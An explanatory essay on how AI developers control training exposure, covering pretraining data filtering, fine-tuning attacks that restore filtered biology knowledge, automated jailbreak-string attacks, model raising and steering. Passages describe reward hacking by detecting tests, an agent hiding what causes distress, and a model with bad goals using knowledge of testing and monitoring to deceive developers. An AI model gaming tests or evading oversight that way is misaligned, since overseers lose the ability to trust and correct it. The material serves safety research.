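# Controlling what an AI system is exposed to while it learns

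## What it means to control what a system learns from

Modern AI systems learn most of their behaviour from examples and from trial and error, rather than from rules written by programmers. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers inside the system, its weights, until its outputs score better on some measure. Nobody can read or correct the finished weights line by line, so developers steer a system largely by controlling its *exposure*: the text and tasks it learns from, the feedback that defines success, and the consequences its own actions can have during training. A *restriction* is any deliberate limit on exposure.

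Researchers disagree about how much restriction helps. If a developer deletes every description of fraud from the training text, the model may be little help to fraudsters, but it may also be poor at spotting a fraudulent letter when a user asks about one.

### How a language model learns

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides development into stages that overlap in practice. After collecting and cleaning an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, developers begin *pretraining*, the first and longest stage. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Suppose the text is "The capital of France is" and the next word is "Paris". If the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.2, the penalty is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. If it gave a probability of 0.5, the penalty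 would be about 0.7. The training program adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty, then moves on to the next token. Over an immense number of these steps, the model learns facts, grammar and styles of argument, because they all help with prediction. The result is a *base model*, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add four more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

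*Post-training* shapes how the pretrained model behaves. In the simplest version, developers show it requests paired with good replies, such as a few thousand letters each followed by a clear summary, and train it to predict the replies. The aim of this stage can be modest. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes on its Alignment Science Blog a small set of chat transcripts meant only to get a pretrained model used to the chat format, not to teach it any particular behaviour.

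Post-training often includes *reinforcement learning*, in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned high rewards. A model might write a program and get a reward of 1 if the program passes a set of tests and 0 if it fails. The reward can also come from people's judgments of the model's answers. The rule by which the system chooses an action in each situation is its *policy*. In pretraining, the model's predictions don't change the corpus, but in reinforcement learning the policy partly determines what the system is exposed to. A system that never tries a method gets no reward for it and so learns nothing about it.

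### Where a developer can intervene

A training set might contain phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving up passwords. The developer can change the *content* of training by deleting the emails (filtering), or keep them and change the *label* by adding a marker or a commentary explaining that they are frauds and how they work. The developer can also change the *order*, for example by showing the model the emails only after it has read a great deal of honest correspondence, which is a simple curriculum. If the model later learns by reinforcement to operate a mailbox, the developer can limit the *permitted actions*, for example with a shield, a component that stops the model from sending messages judged unsafe. Or the developer can change the *surroundings* by giving the model a mailbox inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment from which no message is meant to reach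 a real person.

These interventions affect the learner's evidence in different ways. Deleting the emails removes evidence, labelling them adds some, and postponing them leaves the total unchanged. A sandbox lets the system try the bad action and get feedback without anyone losing a password, provided the isolation works.

### The case for restriction

Post-training can teach a model to refuse a dangerous request, but the knowledge needed to answer it stays in the weights. Someone who finds the right wording or trains the model further may be able to extract that knowledge. Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, compare adding values at the end of training to "putting lipstick on a pig". If a model never acquired the knowledge, an attacker has nothing to extract. This protection works even if the model lacks good values or the developer did not foresee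 the attack.

Learning by trial and error can also cause irreversible harm. A reinforcement learner discovers that an action is bad by taking it and getting a low reward. This works well for chess, but it is a dangerous way to learn which valve in a chemical plant must stay shut. Retraining can change the system afterwards, but it can't undo a gas release or a leak of medical records. A system should never make errors of this sort in the real world, even as practice, and only limiting its actions or surroundings can prevent them.

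Reward also strengthens whatever behaviour came before it, intended or not. If a model passes a sloppy programming test by detecting the test and printing the expected answer, training makes that trick more likely, and the model may be rewarded for it thousands of times before anyone notices. What a model learns early may be particularly hard to undo. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, argue that training appears to be path-dependent, meaning that what a model is exposed to early can have lasting effects on its behaviour.

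That last claim needs some care, because the same researchers also hold that the *good* conduct added in post-training erodes easily under further training. Both claims can be true only if some learned behaviours are harder to remove than others, for instance because the model learned them earlier or in a wider range of situations. A bad habit that a model picks up late and in one narrow setting might then be fairly easy to train away, which would weaken the case for keeping it out altogether.

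### The case for experience

Training gives a learner information only about the situations included in it. If a driving system practises for a million hours on dry roads, training improves its average performance over those hours, none of which involve wet roads. Two systems that drive identically in the dry would get the same score, even if one brakes sensibly in the rain and the other skids. The developer cannot tell from training which of the two has emerged, and training does not select for the better one. Filtering out every example of manipulation puts a model in a similar position with respect to manipulation. The model may still cope by generalising from something related, but it was never tested on this during training.

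Even a developer who removes nothing faces a version of this problem, because the situations a system encounters in use never quite match those in its training. This mismatch is called *distribution shift*. Users phrase things oddly, software changes, and new events occur. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement-learning researchers Silver and Sutton warn that any fixed system can become maladapted to a changing world, giving the examples of failing hardware, a pandemic and a scientific discovery that sets off rapid technological change. They propose agents that learn continually from the results of their own actions, partly so that the agents can move beyond existing human knowledge. An agent trained on the human thought of 5,000 years ago, they suggest, might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits in things, and one trained on the thought of 300 years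 ago in terms of Newtonian mechanics. People got past each of these stages by testing ideas against the world, and Silver and Sutton argue that an agent that cannot do so becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

Silver and Sutton also claim some safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning could recognise that its behaviour is distressing people and change it, and designers could gradually correct a badly chosen reward before it did serious damage. They acknowledge that agents acting on their own for long periods leave people fewer opportunities to intervene, and that systems that move away from human data may be harder to interpret. Their case for safety looks weaker than their case for capability. An agent that adapts to signs of human distress might learn to stop causing distress or to hide what causes it, depending on what the reward measures.

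Another difficulty with restriction, for text as much as for actions, is that a model stays ignorant only until someone supplies the missing information. Bengio and colleagues describe how developers connect finished models to the web and to databases of recent facts, and users can paste in any document. A page that a filter removed from training can turn up in a search result a year later. The model then encounters the material for the first time while responding to a user, with no label and no correction to follow. A defender of restriction can fairly reply that reading instructions does not give a model the competence to carry them out, but this reply is stronger if what was withheld is a skill rather than a fact.

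### Turing's child machine

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), which introduced the imitation game, also proposed educating a machine. Alan Turing initially wanted to save labour, because he estimated that about sixty programmers, working steadily for fifty years and wasting nothing, might write a program able to play the game. He observed that an adult mind comes from its initial state at birth, its education, and "other experience, not to be described as education". He therefore suggested writing a program for a child's mind, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and teaching it the rest. The experimenter would try one child machine, see how well it learned, then alter the design and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection.

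Turing's account of reward and punishment is close to modern reinforcement learning. A punishment signal makes the events just before it less likely to recur, and a reward signal makes them more likely to. He also pointed out that if a teacher has no other way to communicate, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for each wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. Turing therefore wanted "unemotional" channels as well, such as a symbolic language in which the teacher could give orders. Present-day practice is broadly similar, in that text supplies most of the information and reward adjusts what the model does with it.

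Turing expected a learning machine's teacher to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it, though able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He also held that learned processes never produce complete certainty of result, for "if they did they could not be unlearnt". A developer who relies on teaching alone therefore cannot guarantee how a system will behave, and further teaching can undo the tendencies it has learned.

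Turing's report *Intelligent Machinery*, written for the National Physical Laboratory in 1948, likened the infant human cortex to an "unorganized machine" that needs suitable education. According to an editorial introduction to his *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), Turing commonly argued in his writing that an intelligent machine must learn by experience, probably with an outside educator selecting some of the experiences in advance. Developers still face more or less the same question of how much the educator should select and how much to leave to "other experience".

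### From training to raising

Aydin and colleagues developed a modern version of the idea, mainly for safety. They argue that developers came to add values after capabilities by historical accident, because early models were so weak that nobody worried about their values. Their alternative, *model raising*, rewrites the pretraining text so that the model learns values along with knowledge. The rewritten text would have a single first-person narrator. The model would read an account of someone sitting down to read *Moby Dick* rather than the bare opening of the book. Dry information would become part of the narrator's experience, such as a lesson on forestry from a kind grandfather who also talks about stewardship. The narrator would take part in conversations as a student, peer or family member. Material would run from simple to complex, with definitions of honesty early on, historical cases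 of corruption in the middle and hard dilemmas in journalism or medicine later. The developer would commit to a set of values from the first token of training.

"Experience" here means something different from what Silver and Sutton mean by it. A model that reads a first-person story about a lie and its consequences is still predicting text that someone else wrote. It has not itself lied and faced the consequences. Model raising is a very thorough form of control over exposure, because an existing "teacher" model would rewrite all the text the student model receives. The rewritten text can still discuss bad conduct. One sample passage describes reading the biography of a scientist who falsified data, including how one lie required more and ruined the scientist's legacy.

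Aydin and colleagues offer the proposal as an idea to consider and acknowledge that it may well not solve the problem by itself. A developer would have to choose the values at the outset and would lose the supposedly neutral base model that customers can adapt to many purposes. The teacher would also pass on the values from its own conventional training. Those values would be more firmly fixed than before, and any flaws in them could be too.

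Minder and colleagues, including Aydin, have since turned part of the vision into a working method: they insert short first-person reflections, based on a written set of values, into about a tenth of the pretraining documents. Drechsler and Plump (2026) argue in *Formal Raising* that model raising leaves open how anyone could inspect or check the values it conveys. They propose adding explicit, ranked properties for a program to check when the system chooses an action. If an attacker asks where someone is, a true answer violates protection of life and a false one violates only truthfulness, which ranks lower, so the program selects the false answer. But the program relies on another component to describe the situation. If that component fails to recognise the attacker, the check approves the wrong action, so the system still has to learn what danger looks like.

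### How far a model resembles a child

The comparison with upbringing holds in several places. Children absorb norms that nobody states to them, and Aydin and colleagues hope a model will do the same. Parents cannot see inside a child's head any better than Turing's teacher could see inside the machine. Parents also cannot avoid influencing their children. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, a public statement of the character the company wants its models to have, makes the same point about developers, since leaving something alone is also a choice once they decide to create a model. Aydin and colleagues acknowledge that relying on human analogies is dangerous, but add that people are the only known examples of a general intelligence being given values.

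Teaching a model differs greatly from teaching a person, though. A developer can save a copy of a model's weights, try a risky lesson, and restore the copy if the lesson turns out badly, which no parent can do with a child. This makes a model's mistakes much easier to undo, at least when their effects stay inside the model. But copying can also multiply a bad habit, because many instances of one model can run at the same time and all of them share the original's habits. Silver and Sutton point out that language models typically carry little or nothing over from one conversation to the next, whereas a person who makes a mistake at work one day may remember it the next.

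A developer can also choose everything the system learns from. Parents share their influence with schools, friends and the neighborhood. Anthropic says that its influence over Claude is much greater than a parent's, and admits that it has a commercial incentive that might affect the traits it encourages. Full control is difficult in practice, because nobody can read an entire pretraining corpus. Programs do most of the sorting, and they make mistakes.

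People on both sides of the argument compare AI systems to children. Aydin and colleagues want a model to have the stable, curated environment in which a child matures. Physics World reported that Silver, speaking at the 12th Heidelberg Laureate Forum, said today's systems take in information like a student cramming for an exam, while future ones would learn like a baby exploring its world. Children need both protection and exploration, so the analogy does not establish how much of either a model needs.

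### Facts, conduct and skills

Some of the disagreement may come from treating everything a system learns as one kind of thing. A *fact* is something that can be stated in a sentence or a document, such as the boiling point of a solvent or the steps of a synthesis. *Conduct* is what a system tends to do with what it knows, such as reporting a failed test or concealing it. A *skill* is an ability to do something successfully, such as finding the fault in a program or recovering from a mistake partway through a task. Aydin and colleagues similarly refer to "knowledge, skills, and values", and Anthropic traces most foreseeable failures to harmful values, limited knowledge or a lack of the wisdom to turn good values and knowledge into good actions.

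Restriction probably affects facts, skills and conduct differently. A fact is easy to leave out and just as easy to put back, since a user can type it in. A missing skill should be harder to restore, because a description of how to do something is a poor substitute for practice. This helps prevent misuse of a dangerous skill, but it also makes the lack of a useful one harder to fix. Conduct seems the hardest for a developer to add or remove in isolation. Anthropic believes that training on even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects. It gives the example of a model taught always to recommend professional help when emotional topics come up, even when this doesn't help the person. That training might generalise into a model that puts covering itself above the person's needs.

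The distinction also shows that the methods rely on different assumptions. Someone who filters a corpus hopes to remove dangerous facts without damaging useful skills or good conduct. Aydin and colleagues hope for a model whose knowledge, skills and values are so entangled that nobody can separate them.

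## Removing dangerous material from the training text

Filtering pretraining text is most useful for *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download. A company that runs a closed model on its own computers can screen users' questions and the model's answers. But once a model's weights are public, anyone can remove this screening and train the model further, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

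In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested filtering with this problem in mind. They wanted models that know little about biological weapons, but they worked with *proxy knowledge*, meaning facts about virology and laboratory technique that are close to the dangerous material but fairly harmless in themselves. One sample question is which viral vectors carry genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells, which a gene therapist would also want to know.

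### From keyword list to trained model

O'Brien and colleagues started with 24,453 scientific papers that experts had already identified as containing proxy knowledge. They set aside 15,231 of these for building the filter and had a language model extract scientific terms that rarely occur in ordinary text. The model then checked that each term was related to biological risk. The team also removed terms that were too common in general biology, leaving 6,178.

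A program searched every training document for these terms. Matching text takes little compute, and this step alone cleared about 92% of the documents. Any document with two or more listed terms went on to a *classifier*, a small language model trained to estimate how likely a text is to contain proxy knowledge. Its training examples included papers rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, because a classifier trained only on journal papers might have missed the same facts in another form. The classifier scored long documents in chunks, and the pipeline deleted a document if any chunk scored above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1.

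The team then trained models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. The first stage used 500 billion tokens from about 410 million web documents, and the second used 50 billion tokens with more science and more examples of following instructions. One model trained on all the text. A "strong" filter deleted every document with two or more listed terms, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the first stage and 9.36% in the second. A "weak" filter did the same in the first stage but used the classifier in the second, where it deleted 4.96%. Training on filtered data repeated some of the remaining text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

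Filtering added at most 0.83% to the computation needed for training. Fixing a mistake can take far more, because a developer who finds a gap in the filter after training may have to train the whole model again.

### What filters get wrong

Suppose a corpus of 1,000,000 documents contains 1,000 dangerous ones, and a filter catches 95% of these while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. The filter removes 950 dangerous documents and misses 50. It also removes 19,980 of the 999,000 harmless documents. Fewer than one in twenty of the 20,930 documents it removes are dangerous, even though its error rates sound low, because harmless documents are so much more common in the corpus.

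A second stage can save most of the harmless documents, but it also leaves more dangerous ones in the corpus. Suppose a better classifier reviews the 20,930 flagged documents and correctly judges 90% of the dangerous ones and 90% of the harmless ones. The pipeline then deletes 855 dangerous documents and only 1,998 harmless ones, but 145 dangerous documents stay in the corpus instead of 50.

The real pipeline involved the same tradeoff. The keyword list that O'Brien and colleagues built caught about 98% of the test documents with proxy knowledge. Used alone, it removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. When a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 reviewed the documents the list had flagged, this combined filter removed only 0.94%. If the classifier was about right, the keyword list alone removed something like eight harmless documents for every dangerous one. This isn't very surprising, since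 a random sample of the listed terms includes "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine" and "immunosuppressive therapies". The team had deliberately chosen to remove too much rather than risk missing dangerous documents.

### Results on biology and on everything else

To measce what the models knew, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions on proxy knowledge. Some of the questions can be answered without that knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Three other language models got 405 of the 1,273 questions right from the answer options alone, so the team removed those questions. They also ran a second version of the test that never shows the model the options together. The score depends on which of the four answers the model assigns the highest probability after the question.

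| Model | Multiple choice | Answers scored separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | – |

When the models couldn't compare the answer options, filtering reduced their scores to roughly the level of guessing. On multiple-choice questions, it removed only about half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. The remaining lead may reflect some test-taking skill, but it may also reflect some knowledge of biology. Filtering barely changed general ability. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one reading test and probably means little.

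The team tested only base models, which had no chat training and were small by current standards. Making a weapon also takes much more than answering factual questions about viruses, including laboratory skill. The experiment shows that filtering can keep a body of facts out of a model, but it didn't measure how much that would hinder someone trying to make a weapon.

### Training the knowledge back in

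Other methods can also keep the same facts from users. *Circuit breaking*, for instance, trains a finished model so that dangerous text scrambles its internal activity, and it did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice test. Filtering's advantage appeared when O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by fine-tuning them, or training them further, on the papers the filter had targeted. Earlier protections of this kind had failed within a few hundred steps of training, often fewer. The filtered models showed substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens.

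Even without an attacker, fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. Circuit breaking, like other post-training, probably leaves most of the knowledge in the weights, whereas an attacker has to teach a filtered model the subject.

The computing needed for 10,000 steps offers very little protection. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands. They put more weight on the difficulty of getting the data. Building the WMDP tests and datasets cost more than $200,000, and a collection of truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble than a harmless proxy. An attacker who already has such a collection also has less need of the model. Still, nobody knows how good the data would have to be, and a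 stronger attack than the ones the team tried might work faster.

### Filtering words instead of documents

When a mostly harmless document contains one dangerous paragraph, a filter that works on whole documents must either discard the harmless text or keep the dangerous paragraph. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from occasional French phrases in English documents, so they tried filtering individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove it while preserving biology.

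Their classifier uses the words on both sides of a token, since "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security. It also has to mark whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter", rather than just "catheter". There are two ways to filter the medical tokens it marks. With *loss masking*, the tokens stay in the text, but the model receives no penalty or credit for predicting them. With *removal*, a blank marker also replaces each token, so the model never sees the original token.

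Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, and measured the damage as a ratio:

slowdown = (computing used to train the filtered model) ÷ (computing an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well).

For the largest model, deleting whole documents gave a slowdown of about 30 times, and removing tokens gave one of more than 7,000 times. Both slowdowns grew with model size, because filtered models improved less at medicine than unfiltered ones as they got bigger. Prediction improves only slowly with extra computing, so a moderate loss of skill can produce a ratio as large as 7,000. Other tests also showed that the loss was real. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, did slightly worse in biology and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. On everyday health questions, the models trained without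 medical tokens answered correctly at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered one, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

Model size also affects how well the protection resists attacks. Larger models needed less fine-tuning to catch up on medicine, relative to the computing spent on pretraining. Protection by *unlearning*, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model, weakened even faster as models grew. At 1.8 billion weights, the unlearned model needed about one-thirteenth as many tokens to catch up as the model trained with token removal.

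Rathi and Radford tested whether a filtered model can still recognise what it should refuse by training their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

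Their explanation is that the task only requires a model to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. This fits the finding that the filtered models were worse than the unfiltered one at telling neurology from infectious disease. So a developer can probably train a filtered model to avoid a whole subject, but would struggle to get it to answer only the harmless questions within that subject. A model can also recognise that a question is unfamiliar without recognising that it is dangerous. Filtering seems to work differently for toxic language, where a model sees the same words in harmless settings.

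When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. Deleting more aggressively helped to make up for a poor classifier, provided the model was large enough to learn the wanted subjects from what was left, but it also reduced the model's general ability somewhat. They raise the possibility that the trend reverses in far larger models, which might learn a dangerous subject from the few samples that slip through. In the worked example above, the 50 remaining documents would then matter more than the 950 deleted ones. Experiments on models of 1.8 billion weights can't show whether this reversal happens.

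### What companies have done

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, an Anthropic study, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to find and remove harmful text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then pretrained models from scratch. They report that accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33%, measured relative to random guessing, while useful abilities remained intact.

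An unofficial web summary of *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* gives the raw scores as 33.7% before filtering and 30.8% after. If guessing scores 25%, the model's lead over guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, which matches the reported reduction of a third. The absolute drop was only 2.9 points, from a score that was already close to guessing. In *Deep Ignorance*, the lead over guessing on multiple-choice questions fell by between 42% and 50%.

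It is hard to know how widely companies filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data for the models they sell. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI says it filtered the pretraining data of its open-weight model for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the big companies could certainly afford such work but are "incredibly secretive" about it.

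At least one recent open-weight developer has filtered less. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 501 billion weights. The company filtered out sexual content and sensitive personal data, but postponed filters for particular harms until future models. On a text-only test of practical virology, Beam scored 52%, against 21.1% for human experts. Reflection AI nevertheless rates the biological risk as limited, because it considers only the danger a release adds beyond that of comparable open models, several of which score about as well. This argument has some merit, since an attacker can pick the least filtered model available. But every developer can make the same argument, and then none has a reason to filter first.

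### Image models and the parts of a picture

All of these experiments removed knowledge of a subject. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to a skill, the ability to generate unsafe images. They repeatedly trained the same image generator on collections of up to about 8 million pictures, varying the share of unsafe images (such as violence, nudity and self-harm) from none to 9.6%. They then gave each model 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them designed to elicit unsafe pictures, and used automated judges to rate the results.

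More unsafe training images led to more unsafe output. When 9.6% of the training images were unsafe, 26.4% of the generated images were too. That fell to 20.6% when 1.2% of the training images were unsafe, as in the original collection, and to 16.6% when every flagged image was removed. The difference appeared only with prompts meant to elicit unsafe images. Ordinary prompts produced them about 1% of the time, regardless of the training data.

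To test whether the filter had missed some images, Friedrich and colleagues rebuilt the collection using only images that all four of their judges rated safe, but the rate fell only to 13.6%. Most of the training images had come from AI image generators, so the team also tried a filtered collection of real images from the web, which raised the rate to 23.1%.

They conclude by elimination that the model assembles unsafe pictures from safe parts. A generator that can draw people, kitchen knives and red paint can draw most of a violent scene. The results by category fit this account. Nudity and sexual content in the output rose and fell with their presence in training, as one would expect if the model must see such content to reproduce it. Hate and self-harm showed no clear link, perhaps because they depend on how ordinary elements are combined. Replacing the component that interprets prompts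 with one trained to ignore unsafe meanings lowered the rate to 9.6%, so the training images are only part of the cause.

Further training also had a different effect here than in the biology experiments. When Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their cleanest model on attractive, entirely safe pictures, its unsafe rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. They suspect that the model became better at drawing in general, including at drawing unsafe images. Harmless fine-tuning didn't improve the filtered language models' knowledge of biology, because encyclopedia articles don't supply the missing facts about viruses. The effects of filtering seem to last longer when it withholds particular facts than when it tries to prevent a model from combining general abilities.

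### When the prompt supplies what the filter removed

O'Brien and colleagues used 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers to measure how far text supplied in the prompt undoes filtering. Filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking prevented models from using the abstract, so the team recommends combining it with filtering. But an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text got past every defence they tested, including filtering with circuit breaking.

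They partly defend filtering by arguing that someone who can find the right passage can also read it without a model's help. That is convincing when a single abstract answers the question, but less so for a project that draws on a hundred papers, where the model would help find them, compare them and identify what goes wrong. The test didn't cover work of that kind, so it can't show how competently a filtered model with a search engine would assist with it.

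This weakness may even be useful for a closed model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive biology only for users the company trusts.

### Losing the useful half of a subject

Much of the text that would help a weapon-maker also helps people who develop vaccines or track outbreaks. Better classifiers won't remove this *dual-use* problem, because the same document can be both dangerous and valuable. The general tests in these experiments are poor at detecting the useful knowledge lost through filtering, because a model could keep its scores in law, history and everyday reasoning while becoming useless to a virologist.

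Rathi and Radford acknowledge that filtering is hard to get right, since what matters is what the model does for a particular user. They propose two versions of a closed model, a filtered one for the public and a full one for trusted users. The company wouldn't have to train both from scratch, because in their experiments a developer could teach a filtered model the missing material fairly efficiently, though this would still be quite expensive for an attacker. This approach doesn't work for open weights, because publishing the full version gives it to everyone. An open-weight developer has to choose one version, and if it releases the filtered one, users who need the missing material won't have it.

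### Withholding alignment research

Some people would extend filtering to knowledge about AI itself. *Alignment research* studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and includes methods for catching systems that don't. The forum post *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset* argues that a model with bad goals could deceive its developers only if it knew a good deal about its own situation. It would have to know that it is a model in training, how training changes it, how testing differs from real use, and what its overseers look for. If they inspect its internal activity, it would also need some idea of how that works. The post argues that a model could piece most of this together from the internet but couldn't work it out from nothing, so developers should delete alignment forums and machine-learning papers from the training text. This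 would remove about 80% of the relevant material, by the post's own guess.

Companies also want models that can help with alignment research, and a model that has read none of it would make a poor assistant. The post therefore proposes pretraining a model without the material, checking it for safety, and only then fine-tuning a copy on the research. Developers would keep the exact test procedures secret even from that copy. One commenter thought that removing entire websites was too crude and suggested using a language model to find text on narrow topics, such as how developers will test AIs for deception.

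The main objection is that a capable reasoner will rediscover what the developer left out. A system that can reason and keep learning while it works will constantly meet evidence about its situation, and developers are unlikely to give up those abilities because they make the system useful. The post anticipates this objection and responds that nobody knows how much a model could infer, and that deleting the material has little downside.

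Both sides may be right about different kinds of knowledge. Some facts follow from others. A model that knows it is a computer program and that companies test their products can easily conclude that somebody may be testing it. Reasoning alone can't establish other facts, such as which of many possible tests a company uses or how a particular virus behaved in an experiment. To learn those, a model needs a document or a chance to run the experiment itself. So the rediscovery objection seems strong against withholding general ideas and much weaker against withholding details, which favours the commenter's narrow filter over deleting whole sites. Rathi and Radford add that a model forced to work out missing knowledge would have to write down much of its reasoning, giving monitoring programs more chances to detect it. This assumes that the written reasoning accurately reflects the model's thinking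 and that someone is monitoring it, which rarely happens with a downloaded model.

The post also suggests training on plausible but subtly wrong alignment research, to mislead a model with bad goals. O'Brien and colleagues tried something similar with biology by training filtered models on documents with deliberately corrupted facts. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the corrupted documents often raised the models' scores on the real questions. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

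The post offers arguments, but no experiment, about the effect of removing alignment research. *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* describes early work on measuring how much text in popular training datasets discusses AI safety, including how developers test and control models. O'Brien hoped next to train models without this material and see whether they behave differently, which could also show whether training on text about AI misbehaviour encourages it.

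## Keeping harmful material and teaching the model what it is

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on more offensive language were more offensive at first but easier to correct. This is nearly the opposite of what the case for deleting harmful text assumes, which is that a model behaves better if it was never trained on that text.

The team trained language models with about one billion weights on clean web text mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a great deal of abuse. The forum's share of the training text ranged from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points. The clean text was the same in every mixture, so a loss of clean text couldn't explain a worse score. The team trained two models on each mixture, from different random starting points, and each mixture contained between 20.1 and 25.7 billion tokens.

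### Why a rare concept is hard to adjust

As a language model processes text, it turns each token into a long list of numbers, its *activations*. A concept often corresponds to a direction in the space these numbers describe, so more toxic text lies further along a "toxicity" direction. A developer who finds that direction can push the activations the other way while the model generates text, a method known as *steering*. But a model represents far more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles, and a push along one also moves the activations along others.

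Li, Chen and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call *entanglement*:

entanglement of concept i = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j.

Here vᵢ is the direction for concept i, scaled to length one, so the product is the cosine of the angle between two directions. It is 0 when the directions are at right angles and 1 when they coincide. The formula takes the absolute value because opposite directions interfere with each other as much as coinciding ones. Suppose the direction for toxicity has a cosine of 0.1 with the one for politics and 0.8 with the one for casual speech. Toxicity then has an entanglement of 0.8. Pushing the activations 10 units away from toxicity also pushes them 8 units away from casual speech, so the model becomes more formal as well as more polite.

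To see how entanglement depends on training data, the team trained a tiny four-dimensional network on sequences containing twelve patterns. The average entanglement of twelve directions in four dimensions can't be lower than √(8/44), or about 0.43, and in this network it was around 0.8. Patterns that were rare in the training data had higher entanglement than this average, but it fell towards the average as the team added more examples of them. This makes sense because a network that seldom needs to recognise a pattern loses little by letting it share a direction with a common one.

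Nobody knows the full list of concepts in the larger models, so the team used indirect evidence. They trained *probes*, simple classifiers that try to tell toxic statements from harmless ones using only the activations of one small component of the model. Probes on the model with 25% forum text were about one percentage point more accurate on average. The difference is small, but more components reached high accuracy, which matters because steering acts only on the 30 best.

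### Worse before correction, better after it

The team then gave the models 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements about 13 demographic groups. An automated service called Perspective API scored the toxicity of the models' continuations from 0 to 100.

| Correction after pretraining | Clean text only | 10% forum text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
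| Fine-tuning on example replies | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse replies | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without correction, toxicity rose as the forum's share grew from 0 to 20%. With steering, it fell until the share reached about 10% and then rose again, though it stayed below the level of the steered clean model. Li, Chen and colleagues expect that developers will have to find the best share for each model by experiment, and they don't offer 10% as a general rule.

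The 2.6 in the last row makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because strong steering also made the forum-trained model worse at predicting ordinary text. Its average penalty rose from 2.62 to 3.23, while the clean model's rose only from 2.60 to 2.88. A fairer comparison is between the forum-trained model with weak steering and the clean model with strong steering. The forum-trained model was still less toxic (16.3 against 19.8), and its penalty was lower (2.65 against 2.88). On a second set of prompts, though, weak steering left the forum-trained model's toxicity at 20.1, while strong steering brought the clean model's down to 13.3. On those prompts, the benefit was mainly that a given reduction in toxicity did less damage to the model's language.

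These were small models with little training. Perspective API rates how offensive the wording is, so a polite explanation of how to defraud a pensioner would probably get a low toxicity score. The team also ran an automated attack that searches for character strings that make a model comply with harmful requests. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46% of 200 requests against the clean model and 38.5% against the forum-trained one, a difference of only 15 requests. Without steering, it succeeded about 80% of the time against both. The method therefore relies on somebody applying the steering. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave it off, which gives them a more toxic model than filtering would have produced.

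### Six ways to treat one document

The forum posts in this experiment had no labels. The developers trained the model on them as ordinary text and only later used human ratings to find the toxicity direction. *Labelled exposure* puts judgments about the material in the pretraining text.

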